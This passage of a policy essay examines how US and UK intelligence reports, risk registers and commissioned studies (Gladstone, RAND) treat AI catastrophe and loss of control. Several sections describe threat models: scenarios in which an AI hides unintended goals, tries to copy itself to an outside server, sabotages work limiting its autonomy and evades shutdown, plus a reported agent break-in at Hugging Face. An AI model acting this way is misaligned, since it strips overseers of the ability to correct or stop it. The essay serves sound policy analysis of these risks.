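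Lack of space does not explain this, because Gabbard needed only one sentence to explain that quantum computers could break the encryption that protects financial, medical and government information. She might similarly have said that companies can't yet verify whether their most capable AI agents will obey an order to stop. Senators would then have known what to ask about next, whether or not the agencies believed the claim.

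Across the editions discussed here, the change looks like this:

| Edition | What the agencies wrote about AI | Misuse, including by rival states | Reliability failure or loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Automated image analysis and cyber defence; better weapons for adversaries | Assessed, for new technologies as a group | Not in these passages |
| 2019 | A race likely to speed up application-specific systems | Assessed, but without a specific harm | Not in these passages |
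| 2024 | Deepfakes, AI-generated viruses, repression across borders | Assessed, with a likelihood and a rough date | Not in these passages |
| 2025 | Russian deepfakes and battlefield AI; China's aim to lead by 2030 | Deepfakes mentioned; China's ambition assessed | Not in these passages |
| 2026 | China's progress; AI in targeting; human control; "risk of AI autonomy" | Assessed, most fully in the testimony on cyberattacks | Mentioned |

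The ratings apply only to the passages described above, none of which mentions existential risk.

### Klippenstein's case for listening to the spies

On 14 September 2026, when warnings of extinction were common in the news, the independent American journalist Ken Klippenstein published a reassuring conclusion he had drawn from the 2026 report.

Klippenstein argues that almost everyone in the debate has a commercial interest in it. AI companies profit from frightening people, because a technology ranked with nuclear weapons seems too important for public interference. Their best-known critics have interests too. Yann LeCun, until recently Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, promote open-weight models, which developers release for others to download. Federal licensing would hurt companies that release such models and probably help Anthropic and OpenAI, which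 sell access to theirs. Klippenstein thinks the intelligence agencies are the most reasonable participants in the debate. He reads them as saying that AI "simply magnifies threats that are already there".

Klippenstein notes that agencies have reasons to exaggerate threats. Schneier on Security's *The 2016 National Threat Assessment* (2016) describes the annual presentation as the Director's chance to set priorities and prepare Congress for budget requests. If agencies with that incentive still don't mention extinction, perhaps they don't believe it is a threat.

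The first problem is his evidence. He quotes three sentences from the 2026 report and calls them the "sum total" of what the agencies say about the dangers of AI. These are the two sentences on control and one from the foreword about the significant impact that AI and quantum computing are expected to have on national security.

That count is wrong. Defense One also quotes the agencies as saying that other powers' progress in AI "is challenging U.S. economic competitiveness and national security advantages", and that China is driving adoption at scale with its talent, data and government money. There is also the passage about targeting. In a national threat assessment, a rival that is catching up with the United States is a danger, and the sort that Klippenstein says the agencies care about, so these sentences belong in the count even if they concern competition and warfare rather than the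 dangers of AI as such.

The sentences Klippenstein left out support him better than the ones he chose. They describe China competing and armies fighting as they did before, but with a better tool. Montgomery and Yang (2026), in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*, also read the technology chapter as being about "force multipliers" for adversaries. They work at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, and complain that the agencies underestimate America's enemies, so they have no obvious reason to share Klippenstein's view. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, sees mainly a contest between states over AI, quantum computing and advanced chips.

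The two sentences on control don't fit Klippenstein's summary, because a machine that escapes human control need not magnify the threat from an existing enemy. Gabbard's spoken version is even harder to reconcile with his summary, because machines that "autonomously violate" American interests sound like a new kind of threat. Klippenstein could fairly answer that two vague sentences are weak evidence of a worry, but they also do little to show that the agencies have considered the worry and found it groundless.

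His claim that the report contains "no human extinction, no superintelligence, no machine uprising" is better supported, since none of the passages that he or Defense One quotes mentions any of these.

### The Homeland Threat Assessment

Klippenstein's other official source is the Homeland Threat Assessment, in which the US Department of Homeland Security describes dangers inside the country. The department wrote that AI was "adding layers of complexity to the threats we face". Klippenstein sorts its concerns into five groups:

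- disinformation, deepfakes and election interference
- cyber operations and financial crime
- radicalisation by violent extremists
- the spread of chemical and biological knowledge
- people breaking AI's safety controls or poisoning its training data

He points out that virtually all of these threats are older than AI. The exception is the last, since nobody could break an AI system's safety controls before such systems existed. In the army's case, an enemy might add false records to the supply system's training data to make winter demand for diesel look low. The battalion would run out of fuel again, this time through sabotage. This would be misuse that works by causing a reliability failure, but not loss of control, because the officers could still halt the system and correct its orders once they noticed.

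The list supports the claim that the department was thinking about people who misuse AI, but it doesn't show that the result of such misuse would be modest. The atomic bomb also magnified an existing threat, since air forces had been destroying cities for years before 1945. Klippenstein traces official anxiety about chemical and biological weapons at least to the Clinton administration, but how long officials have worried is little evidence of how much AI adds to the threat. In September 2026, Anthropic reported blocking a request for help with research to make the chikungunya virus progressively more harmful, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026). The company said such work could lead to vaccines or to a more dangerous pathogen.

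Klippenstein also relies on studies by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon. But the Los Angeles Times notes that RAND's reassurance about AI and nuclear weapons applied only "at present".

### What can an omission show?

Klippenstein's argument also depends on the assumption that the agencies would have written about extinction or loss of control if they took those risks seriously. There are several reasons to doubt this, though some are weaker than they look.

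The report is organised around hostile actors, including drug cartels, terrorists, China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Defense One observed that AI does not fit neatly among them because it affects all of them. A system that escaped control in California would have no foreign sponsor, and American intelligence agencies mainly watch foreigners. The agencies may regard the safety of an American company's product as someone else's responsibility.

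But the format also allows for threats without an enemy. Gabbard's prepared remarks include infectious diseases that spread from Africa to new regions, and all versions include surges of migration from unstable countries. A computer system could likewise be included even if it had no hostile intent.

The report mainly covers the coming year, but the agencies also allowed for threats "where a near-term focus may help head off greater threats in the future". They used this exception to include a missile forecast for 2035, and could have used it for AI too.

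Political priorities are a better explanation. Gabbard told both committees that the assessment followed the structure of priorities in President Trump's National Security Strategy. Defense One found almost nothing in the 2026 report or the Senate hearing about the use of AI in election interference or disinformation, which officials had discussed at length in 2024. The threat had not gone away. In the same week as the hearing, the European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said that AI had taken "cognitive warfare to the next level". Defense One links the lack of discussion to a campaign by the Republican Party and the Trump administration to dismantle American efforts against misinformation.

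This weakens Klippenstein's argument, because disinformation comes first in his own list from the Homeland Threat Assessment. If leaving a danger out of the 2026 report meant that the agencies had dismissed it, they would have dismissed disinformation too. The omission also weakens the point about budgets. Agencies may gain from exaggerating threats, but they gain little from publicising one that their president does not want to hear about. Klippenstein himself says that Trump presents AI as part of a new cold war with China in which America must not slow down, so Trump may not want to hear about loss of control.

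Schneier on Security described the 2016 text as an unclassified summary of a much longer secret document, and the 2026 foreword offers policymakers "additional information in a classified setting". The secret material could include a detailed warning about loss of control, or a paper that dismisses the idea entirely. This secrecy makes the public text weaker evidence for Klippenstein's view without making it evidence for his opponents'.

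The strongest objection is that in September 2026 Klippenstein was describing what the agencies think from two documents that predate the summer's events. For one, the agencies used information available up to 14 March 2026, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The other, the edition of the Homeland Threat Assessment he cites, dates from the autumn of 2024. The House intelligence committee, which had heard Gabbard's warning about machines in March, sounded less relaxed by September. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) reported on 1 September that the committee had warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI and other new technologies could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001.

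## Long-range forecasts and national risk registers

Annual threat assessments mostly cover the next year, but governments also publish forecasts that look between five and thirty years ahead. These forecasts describe several possible futures and rarely estimate how likely each one is. Planners use them to check whether a policy would work in each future. National risk registers list the emergencies a country should prepare for and score each one by likelihood and severity.

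In principle, long-range scenarios suit the argument about loss of control, because they can include a catastrophe without anyone having to show that it is probable. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from Britain's Government Office for Science, explains that more data or better calculation helps with a risk, but that under deep uncertainty even the range of outcomes is unknown. The office's officials therefore prefer to test policies against several scenarios. The drawback is that later events can hardly prove such a document wrong, since it makes no prediction.

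### "Runaway AI"

From 1997, the US National Intelligence Council published *Global Trends* every four years to give each new administration a view of the next two decades. The 2021 edition, *Global Trends 2040*, has a long chapter on technology, much of it about jobs, surveillance and rivalry with China. In the last paragraph, headed "Existential Risks", the Council warns that technology may add to the threats that "could damage life on a global scale", and continues: "Anthropomorphic risks include runaway AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology weapons, or nuclear war."

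The writers presumably meant "anthropogenic" (caused by humans) rather than "anthropomorphic" (human-shaped), and nobody seems to have checked the sentence carefully. The writers also don't define "runaway AI". It most likely means AI that people can no longer stop, which would be loss of control, but it could also mean AI that improves itself faster and faster.

The Council calls these events "low-probability, high-impact" and says they are hard to forecast and expensive to prepare for, although early planning can provide some resilience. It applies this single judgement of likelihood to four very different dangers, so a reader can't tell whether it thought runaway AI more likely than nuclear war or far less likely.

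Elsewhere in the chapter, the National Intelligence Council makes several points that are close to steps in the safety argument, but it never connects them to the runaway AI at the end of the chapter. A chart of machine intelligence runs from antilock brakes and spam filters up to AGI, with the note "AGI emergence and capability are unclear". The Council warns that opaque AI decisions can have unexpected outcomes, and that using AI widely in war raises the risk of unintended escalation. It also expects countries that are trying to catch up to choose technologies before they fully understand the implications, but its worry there is that they will waste their investment.

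### The cancelled edition

The next edition of Global Trends was due in 2025. On 20 August of that year, Gabbard announced an overhaul of her office, which ODNI (2025) said would shrink it by more than 40 per cent. The units she abolished included the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote Global Trends.

According to ODNI's *Fact Sheet*, Gabbard's team reviewed a draft of the new *Global Trends* and found that it broke "professional analytic tradecraft standards" to push a political agenda that ran counter to all of the president's national security priorities. ODNI did not identify the standards or the passages at issue, and nothing in its explanation concerns AI. A forecast can be sound even if it contradicts a president's priorities, so that conflict is not evidence of poor tradecraft. Former officials instead told the New York Times that the draft's findings on climate change had become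 an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels, according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*.

Axios' *Tulsi Gabbard green-lights plans to slash ODNI staff* (2025) reports that ODNI had nearly 2,000 staff in February 2025 and about 1,300 after the reorganisation. When ODNI cut its centres for foreign influence, weapons proliferation and cyber threats, it named other offices that already did similar work, but it named none for long-range forecasting. Gabbard also told the intelligence agencies' research arm to work on near-term gaps rather than "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant".

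Gabbard closed the unit responsible for studying where such risks might lead by the 2040s seven months before she warned the Senate about autonomous machines. The National Intelligence Council itself remained in place, and its analysts may still look decades ahead.

### Britain's scenarios of 2023

Britain published three papers on AI before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously* describes one as covering current capabilities and risks, including loss of control, and another as drawing partly on intelligence assessments. The latter, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, calls the aggregate risk "significant" and forecasts that physical dangers will grow as AI enters critical infrastructure.

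The Government Office for Science's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023) looked further ahead than the other papers, setting out five scenarios for 2030. Officials started with five factors that were both important and uncertain: how capable AI would be, who would control access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate. Taking two extremes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The officials discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and experts voted for the final five.

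In one scenario, open-source agents hijack other people's data and computing power to finish their tasks. In another, a company launches a system that it calls AGI. The system passes every agreed check, but the evaluators are not sure whether it behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. This was a good guess for 2023, since leading models now regularly recognise tests. The remaining scenarios involve mass unemployment, widespread misuse, and AI that falls short of expectations.

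The Government Office for Science found "insufficient evidence to rule out" that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat if it were misaligned, misused or inadequately controlled. It added that many experts thought this highly unlikely.

By itself the first half of that finding commits the officials to very little, because there is insufficient evidence to rule out all sorts of things. But they went on to say what would have to happen. The AI would have to outpace the measures against it, gain control over critical systems such as weapons or finance, and avoid being switched off. They also described three ways of getting there:

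- a misaligned system pursues its goal against human interests and resists correction
- one company's model comes to underlie many key systems, which then fail together
- people hand over more and more control until they depend irreversibly on systems they don't understand

The last of these could happen without a hostile machine or a sudden escape. If the army's officers forgot how to route a convoy, they could no longer safely switch off the supply system, even if it had always followed instructions.

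The officials noted that many of the people who claimed AGI was imminent had a commercial interest in it, a complaint Klippenstein also made three years later. They drew a more careful conclusion from it than he did. The experts they consulted gave estimates for the arrival of AGI that ranged from 2025 to 2070 to never, so the officials set the argument over AGI aside and asked which abilities would be dangerous. Their list includes self-improvement, evading shutdown, and behaving differently in training and in use.

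### "Take-Off"

By June 2026 the wording had gone further than saying the risk could not be ruled out. The Government Office for Science's new scenarios, developed with Britain's AI Security Institute, list as a key finding that AI "could cause serious, potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

The "Take-Off" scenario is the most detailed account of loss of control in any document discussed so far. From 2029, the leading American system outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It acquired unintended goals during training, including resistance to human control, and it hides them. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but its operators, who are in an arms race with China, dismiss the concern. They give it control of critical systems, and it quietly sabotages work that might limit its autonomy. In the outlook to 2040,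 such systems might use cyberattacks or dangerous science to keep power and, in the most extreme case, threaten human existence.

All four of Carlsmith's claims about control appear in this scenario, so British officials evidently consider the whole chain plausible enough to plan against. They have not shown that it is probable, and they say that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside the report's scope. Being one of five scenarios does not give it a 20 per cent chance, because the officials chose the five to stretch policymakers' thinking. In 2023 they had deliberately left out benign futures, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report (Annex C)*.

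A less dramatic scenario, "Open Frontier", may be more useful. In it, AI progress slows after 2028, and AI still can't match people at open-ended work. Even so, operators occasionally lose control of systems, which then gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. The scenario suggests that loss of control could be a problem even if progress is slow, whereas sceptics who expect slow progress often treat it as a problem for superintelligence. One month after the scenario's publication, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

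### Defence planners and chronic risks

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Global Strategic Trends* (2024) looks furthest ahead, to 2055. It describes six drivers of change, 22 trends and five scenarios for people who plan military capabilities and wider government policy. One trend is that societies and economies will become increasingly automated and "artificial intelligence-dependent". This dependence could end in the irreversible reliance that the Government Office for Science described, but the trend as worded concerns how far AI spreads and does not address whether anyone could still switch it off.

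Britain's National Risk Register covers emergencies, while the UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* covers dangers that build up over years. The analysis lists "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence" alongside biodiversity loss, demographic change and shifts in terrorism. The chronic category suits growing dependence on AI or a slow rise in fraud, but it is a poor fit for an AI system's sudden escape. If a copy of an army's supply system kept placing orders from a depot server, for example, the army would face an immediate emergency.

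Of these documents, the three that discuss the dangers of advanced AI most directly compare as follows:

| Document | Looks ahead to | Loss of control | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Trends, 2021 | 2040 | Mentioned, as "runaway AI" | Assessed only as a group of "low-probability" events |
| *Future risks of frontier AI*, 2023 | 2030 | Assessed: mechanism and necessary conditions | Assessed: pathways, and experts' views of the likelihood |
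| *AI Scenarios 2030*, 2026 | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Assessed: mechanism and a date, but no likelihood | Assessed: an extreme outcome of lost control, with no likelihood |

None of them requires action on either concern. The 2023 paper suggests measures such as compulsory reporting of large training runs and tripwires that shut down a misbehaving system, but it is not government policy. The 2026 scenarios come with optional exercises for departments.

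### Scoring something that has never happened

A risk register demands exactly what the scenario writers decline to supply, a likelihood. Take an invented register that scores each risk from 1 to 5 twice and multiplies the scores:

| Score | Chance within five years | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.01% | Under £10 million |
| 2 | 0.01–0.1% | £10–100 million |
| 3 | 0.1–1% | £100 million–£1 billion |
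| 4 | 1–10% | £1–10 billion |
| 5 | Over 10% | Over £10 billion |

Suppose the town with the army's main depot has had four severe floods in 200 years, a 2 per cent chance each year. The chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent, which scores 4 for likelihood. Past floods of this size cost about £300 million, which scores 3 for impact. Multiplying the two gives the flood 12 out of a possible 25, and the clerk can show the records to anyone who disputes the score.

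The clerk then tries to enter human extinction after a loss of control, which scores 5 for damage. One expert puts the likelihood at 12 per cent, another at 0.5 per cent and a third at 0.001 per cent, which score 5, 3 and 1. Multiplying the two scores gives a total of 25, 15 or 5, so the risk could rank far above or far below the flood depending on which expert the clerk consults. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle the score, because the result depends on the type of average. The arithmetic mean is about 4.2 per cent, which scores 4. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three estimates multiplied together, is about 0.18 per cent, which scores 3.

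The lack of past cases is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose AI systems capable of causing the disaster have existed for three years without it happening. Even if the chance of disaster had been 63 per cent each year, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of getting through all three years without one (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). Three years of safety therefore rule out only very high annual probabilities. The systems also change from year to year, so a good record with older ones may not apply to newer ones.

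The damage scale is also a problem because it is capped at 5, so extinction scores the same as an £11 billion factory fire. Without the cap, even the most sceptical expert's estimate of a 0.001 per cent chance of extinction would mean 80,000 expected deaths in a population of 8 billion, compared with about two for a flood that would kill 20 people.

### Leave it out?

That last calculation is also a reason to keep such risks off the register. If a tiny invented probability is enough to rank a risk above every flood, anyone who imagines a big enough catastrophe can put it at the top of the list. A score of 15 for extinction would look as solid as the flood's 12, although no records support it. Including such risks could also distract from more immediate ones. The Government Office for Science warned in 2023 that concentrating on unpredictable future risks at the expense of clear near-term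 ones "would be inefficient", and argued that work on today's harms is good preparation for some future ones.

This is true of only some of them, however. Checking an AI system for biased decisions does not show officials whether it would resist an order to stop. According to the same paper, methods for keeping control of future systems are "not well developed", and dangerous abilities could arrive faster than the measures against them. None of the three experts put the risk at zero, but planners will in practice treat it as zero if a register omits it for lack of a number.

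There is a strong case for not scoring the extreme outcome, but that doesn't justify leaving it out of a register. A register could list it without a number and explain why. It could then score a smaller event, such as the service outages caused by rogue systems in "Open Frontier". Governments already know roughly what an outage costs, and the Hugging Face attack is a first case they can work from. To prepare for such an outage, they would also have to decide who may order a data centre to disconnect, and how quickly. Officials would need the same answers in the extreme case.

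## Studies commissioned from outside government

Officials without their own estimate of the likelihood of an AI catastrophe can ask outsiders for one. Since 2017, American departments have put versions of the question to a university, a start-up and a think tank, and more than 30 countries and international bodies have nominated advisers to a scientific review that covers it. None of these outsiders gave a number that officials could enter in a risk register. Their conclusions range from a plan for emergency controls on AI companies to a suggestion that AI takeover is mainly a topic for philosophers.

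Greg Allen and Taniel Chan of Harvard wrote an early study, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for IARPA, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies. It came out in July 2017, six months after JASON had advised the Pentagon to keep its spending on AGI research modest. Allen and Chan looked at how the United States had managed earlier technologies such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, and made reducing catastrophic risk one of three goals for AI policy. They recommended that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organisations devoted to AI safety, and that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund work on fail-safe designs. They did not estimate how likely AI was to escape control.

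### Gladstone's plan for the State Department

In November 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, the State Department commissioned Gladstone AI, a firm of four people, to study the risks of advanced AI. The firm published its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), in March 2024. *Defense in Depth* consists mostly of proposals for government action, and sets out two categories of catastrophic risk, weaponisation and loss of control.

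Weaponisation is a form of misuse. For example, a foreign power might steal a model from a poorly guarded American company and use it against the United States. The plan uses "loss of control" only for an AGI that no human effort can contain, so a rogue copy of the army's supply system on a depot server would not count.

They describe a race among the leading companies, all of which had said that they expected or intended to build AGI by the end of the decade. Competition was pushing the companies to spend on capabilities at the expense of safety. Carlsmith's argument relies on similar incentives to deploy AI systems. Much of the evidence in the plan's summary comes from the companies' own statements, including their executives' warnings. These statements show that the companies took the danger seriously, but some readers will discount them for the reason Klippenstein gave, that frightening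 people can be good for business.

The plan became known for the claim that AI could pose an "extinction-level" threat. In a footnote, Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as risks of events "up to and including events that would lead to human extinction". This definition puts extinction at the upper end of a range but does not estimate how likely it is. According to a disclaimer on the cover, the authors' views "do not reflect" those of the State Department or the government. This wording is blunter than the usual "do not necessarily reflect", and news stories that describe the plan as a government warning are wrong.

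Harris and colleagues wanted the government to start with interim safeguards and export controls on the AI supply chain, then train officials, draw up contingency plans and fund safety research. Congress would later establish criminal and civil liability for harm and create an agency with the power to license AI development. Treaties would then extend the rules abroad, and an International AI Agency would check that countries followed them.

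### Eighteen months of warning

According to *Time* magazine, the full plan would also make it illegal to train a model with more than a certain amount of computing power. The new agency would set the limit, which could, for example, be just above the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4.

The reasoning behind such limits rests on "breakout" time, which in nuclear arms control is how long a state would need to make enough material for a bomb. Harris and colleagues use the term for how long an actor would need to train, from scratch, a system as capable as the best in existence. Their example rules are meant to make training an equivalent of GPT-4 take 18 months under worst-case assumptions. The government could use that time to notice the attempt and respond.

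An actor's computing power limits how quickly it can train a model, because training takes a certain amount of calculation. In a hypothetical case where training takes 1,800 units of calculation, an actor whose chips deliver 100 units a month will need 18 months. Regulators who want 18 months' warning must therefore keep every unlicensed actor at or below 100 units a month.

If better training methods cut the work to a third within a year, the same chips could do it in six months. To get back to 18 months, regulators would have to limit everyone to about 33 units a month, which would mean taking away chips that people already owned. A fixed threshold gets weaker as methods improve, and tightening it becomes politically harder the more people it affects.

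A second problem is that a limit on a model's initial training run does not cover techniques applied afterwards. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from these techniques, which include letting the model use more computing power while it works out an answer.

Harris and colleagues anticipated part of this. They expected regulators to choose their own thresholds and update them as the technology changed, and they proposed an AI observatory to keep the government informed. This is a fair answer if the observatory can find out how efficient the companies' methods have become. But companies have good commercial reasons to keep that secret, so the scheme depends on a power to make them disclose it.

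### Two hundred conversations

Gladstone spent 13 months on the plan and spoke to more than 200 people in government, AI companies, cloud computing firms and safety organisations. Such interviews are a good way to learn what informed people worry about, but a weaker way to establish that they are right. People in AI safety read many of the same papers, so agreement among them counts for less than if they had formed their opinions independently.

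In *Avoiding extinction*, an interview with GZERO, Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, says the firm sought out every important group with an informed opinion, including sceptics about AI risk, and spoke to staff who build AI as well as those who work on safety. It also held workshops at which government experts on weapons of mass destruction challenged its analysis and recommendations. These steps made the firm less likely to hear only from people who were already worried. Weapons experts are well placed to judge what someone could do with a stolen model, but they have no special knowledge of whether an AI system would resist being switched off.

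CNN reported that some employees of AI companies had privately given Gladstone their estimates of the chance that an AI incident would have "global and irreversible effects" during 2024. The estimates ran from 4 to 20 per cent. Because the employees were anonymous, outsiders cannot check who they were or what they based their estimates on. According to CNN, Gladstone called the estimates informal and probably biased. No such incident happened in 2024, but that is weak evidence against the estimates, since even the highest implied an 80 per cent chance that none would.

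Estimates from named people are not much more help. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several for the chance of an AI catastrophe: 99.99 per cent from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 per cent from Elon Musk, and 10 to 25 per cent from Dario Amodei. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said 10 to 20 per cent, but added that anyone who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Some of the people quoted mean extinction by catastrophe, while others mean the collapse of civilisation.

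Greg Allen, who had co-written the Harvard study and was by then at the think tank CSIS, raised a political objection. He told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training above a threshold, because its policy was to attach extra requirements to large training runs, not to outlaw them. Harris, who was more hopeful, told GZERO that many executives and staff at the leading companies wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome "common-sense safeguards". He added that governments had already taken bold action on nuclear weapons and biotechnology.

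Both could be right, since an executive can welcome safeguards in general and still oppose a ban on the company's next model. Harris and colleagues also concede that excessive regulation could harm innovation, and that some of their recommendations may be flawed and need vetting by specialists. Allen's objection is about what Washington would accept, not about whether the danger is real.

### RAND compares AI with volcanoes

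In 2022, Congress asked for a broader study in the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act. The law required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide or end humanity within 30 years. The Department of Homeland Security gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for it. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers six hazards: AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes.

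Putting AI in that company shows how little anyone can measure about it:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear geological evidence that eruptions happen |
| Asteroid about 3 km wide | About once in 10 million years | Past impacts and astronomical observation |
| Nuclear war this century | Estimates from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood |
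| AI catastrophe | "Deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

A rate of one eruption in 15,000 years gives a chance of about 0.2 per cent over the 30 years that the law specified, but no such calculation is possible for AI. Willis and colleagues use "deep uncertainty" to mean that analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the important causes interact, what probabilities to use, or how to value the outcomes. More data would eventually establish the rate of eruptions, but it would not by itself resolve a disagreement about which model of AI progress to use.

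Willis and colleagues treat AI mainly as an amplifier of other dangers, because people are building it into systems that can already cause catastrophes. This doesn't require superintelligence. A program that supports military decisions might wrongly report an incoming nuclear strike, and a leader might order retaliation. Or a government that trusts its sensors and AI too much might believe it could destroy all its rival's nuclear forces at once, and start a war it would otherwise have avoided. People still make the final decision in both cases, which Willis and colleagues think is much more likely than an AI system launching weapons by itself.

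AI could make dangerous knowledge about pandemics easier to obtain, but using it would still require materials and physical tools. For finance, the study cites Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in one day in 2012 because of faulty new software. That loss was not a global catastrophe. According to the study, whether a similar failure could become one depends on how fragile and interconnected the affected systems are, not on any revolutionary ability of the AI.

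The amplifier view has the practical advantage that a government can respond with measures it already understands. If AI makes an accidental nuclear war more likely, for example, the government can keep people in charge of launch decisions. But the amplifier view, like Klippenstein's reading of the threat assessment, makes it easy to overlook a new danger, such as a system that evades its operators.

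### "No compelling evidence"

Willis and colleagues include a short passage on AI takeover, remarking that no report on AI catastrophe would be complete without it. They consider the likelihood of a takeover within a century unknowable. For the next 30 years, they find "no compelling evidence that such a scenario could occur", and they describe the hypotheses as "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

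This is a strong statement about technology up to the 2050s, and it has little support. A footnote cites two works. One is about AI consciousness, which is irrelevant because a system can evade shutdown without being conscious. The other is about whether the sudden new abilities that researchers had noticed in language models were a mirage. That is relevant, since gradual gains in ability are easier to anticipate, but a system can also become dangerous gradually.

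The rest of the chapter is also less confident than this passage. It reports that researchers disagree about whether AI progress will slow down for lack of resources or continue through new methods, perhaps with AI systems improving themselves. It cites a 2022 survey of 559 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate was a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out "extremely bad", for instance through human extinction. In another study, 80 participants, many with a background in existential risk, put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent. These opinions are poor evidence, for the same reasons that Gladstone's interviews are. But if nobody has good evidence either way, the summary is right to call the likelihood deeply uncertain. It even lists "human disempowerment" among the possible consequences of AI.

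They have a stronger point when they ask what a very capable AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. Gladstone's summary says little about this, and it is a fair question for anyone who moves straight from "people lose control" to "everyone dies". A second RAND study tried to answer it.

### Could AI kill everyone?

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed this one himself and worked on it with an engineer and a mathematician. It belongs here because RAND does so much of the government's security research, but there is no sign that a department commissioned it. The team published it in May 2025 as *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, and Vermeer explained it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

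The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. People are adaptable, numerous and spread over the whole planet, so killing nearly everyone is not enough to cause extinction. The researchers examined three routes and asked only whether an AI system could succeed, leaving aside whether it would want to.

The first was nuclear war. Nine countries have more than 12,000 warheads between them, but Vermeer writes that even if AI launched every one, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the study's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with these weapons.

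Pathogens worried the researchers more. Even so, a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of 8 billion people would leave 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. Some communities would also isolate themselves. To cause extinction, an AI system would therefore have to keep acting against the survivors after society had broken down. The researchers could not tell whether pathogens were a likely extinction risk, but they could not rule it out.

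The third route was malicious geoengineering, the deliberate release of industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does. Unlike ordinary climate change, this might leave people nowhere to live. The researchers called it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but found it unclear what AI would contribute.

In all three cases, they concluded, AI would need four things:

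1. the aim of causing extinction
2. control over important physical systems, such as weapons or factories
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, and to stay hidden for long enough
4. the ability to keep going without people to maintain it

If any one of the four conditions is missing, the attempt fails. A defence department can therefore reduce the risk by blocking whichever condition is easiest to block. Vermeer thinks it plausible that someone will build AI that meets all four, perhaps unintentionally.

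The researchers were wise not to attach a probability to the list, because the four conditions are probably not independent. A system good enough at deceiving people might use that skill to get access to factories and have machines built to maintain it. If each condition had a 10 per cent chance of being met and all were independent, the chance of meeting all four would be 0.1⁴, or 0.01 per cent. If the last three always came together, the chance would be 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, which is a hundred times higher.

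### Control takes far less than killing everyone

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns about such risks, replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that it saw no reason why an advanced AI should confine itself to three routes that researchers had picked in advance. This is a serious limit on the method. The team cannot prove its hypothesis however many scenarios fail, because a single convincing one would refute it and the next might work.

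The Observatory's other objection, which is even stronger, is that people who seize power by force usually do it by breaking resistance, and very rarely by killing the whole population. When Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, about 1,150 people died, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population of 9 million, and the country surrendered. The comparison is imperfect, since a German army was already fighting in the Netherlands. Once in control, an AI system could take as long as necessary over anything that followed, and could have people do the work.

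One reader replied that this criticism unfairly changes the question, because RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods of extinction. That is a fair defence of the study, but it doesn't justify the broader reassurance that people may take from it. A nuclear war that left a few thousand survivors, or a permanent loss of people's ability to govern the world, could be an existential catastrophe without causing extinction.

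The first of the four conditions has a similar problem. Vermeer writes that none of the scenarios could happen by accident, which is true of the three he studied because each is a deliberate attack. But the safety argument is that a system pursuing some other goal could take control away from people without wanting anyone extinct.

Vermeer also argues against halting AI development. In Scientific American, he writes that a shutdown makes sense only if people care little about the benefits of AI, and that they shouldn't give these up to avoid a "highly uncertain catastrophe". But his team did not estimate how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who put the chance of extinction at one in ten could accept the whole study and still want to stop, though hardly anyone would at one in a million. His case for safety research is sounder, because he argues that it would also reduce lesser and more certain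 harms. White House advisers defended their policies in much the same way in 2016.

### The international review

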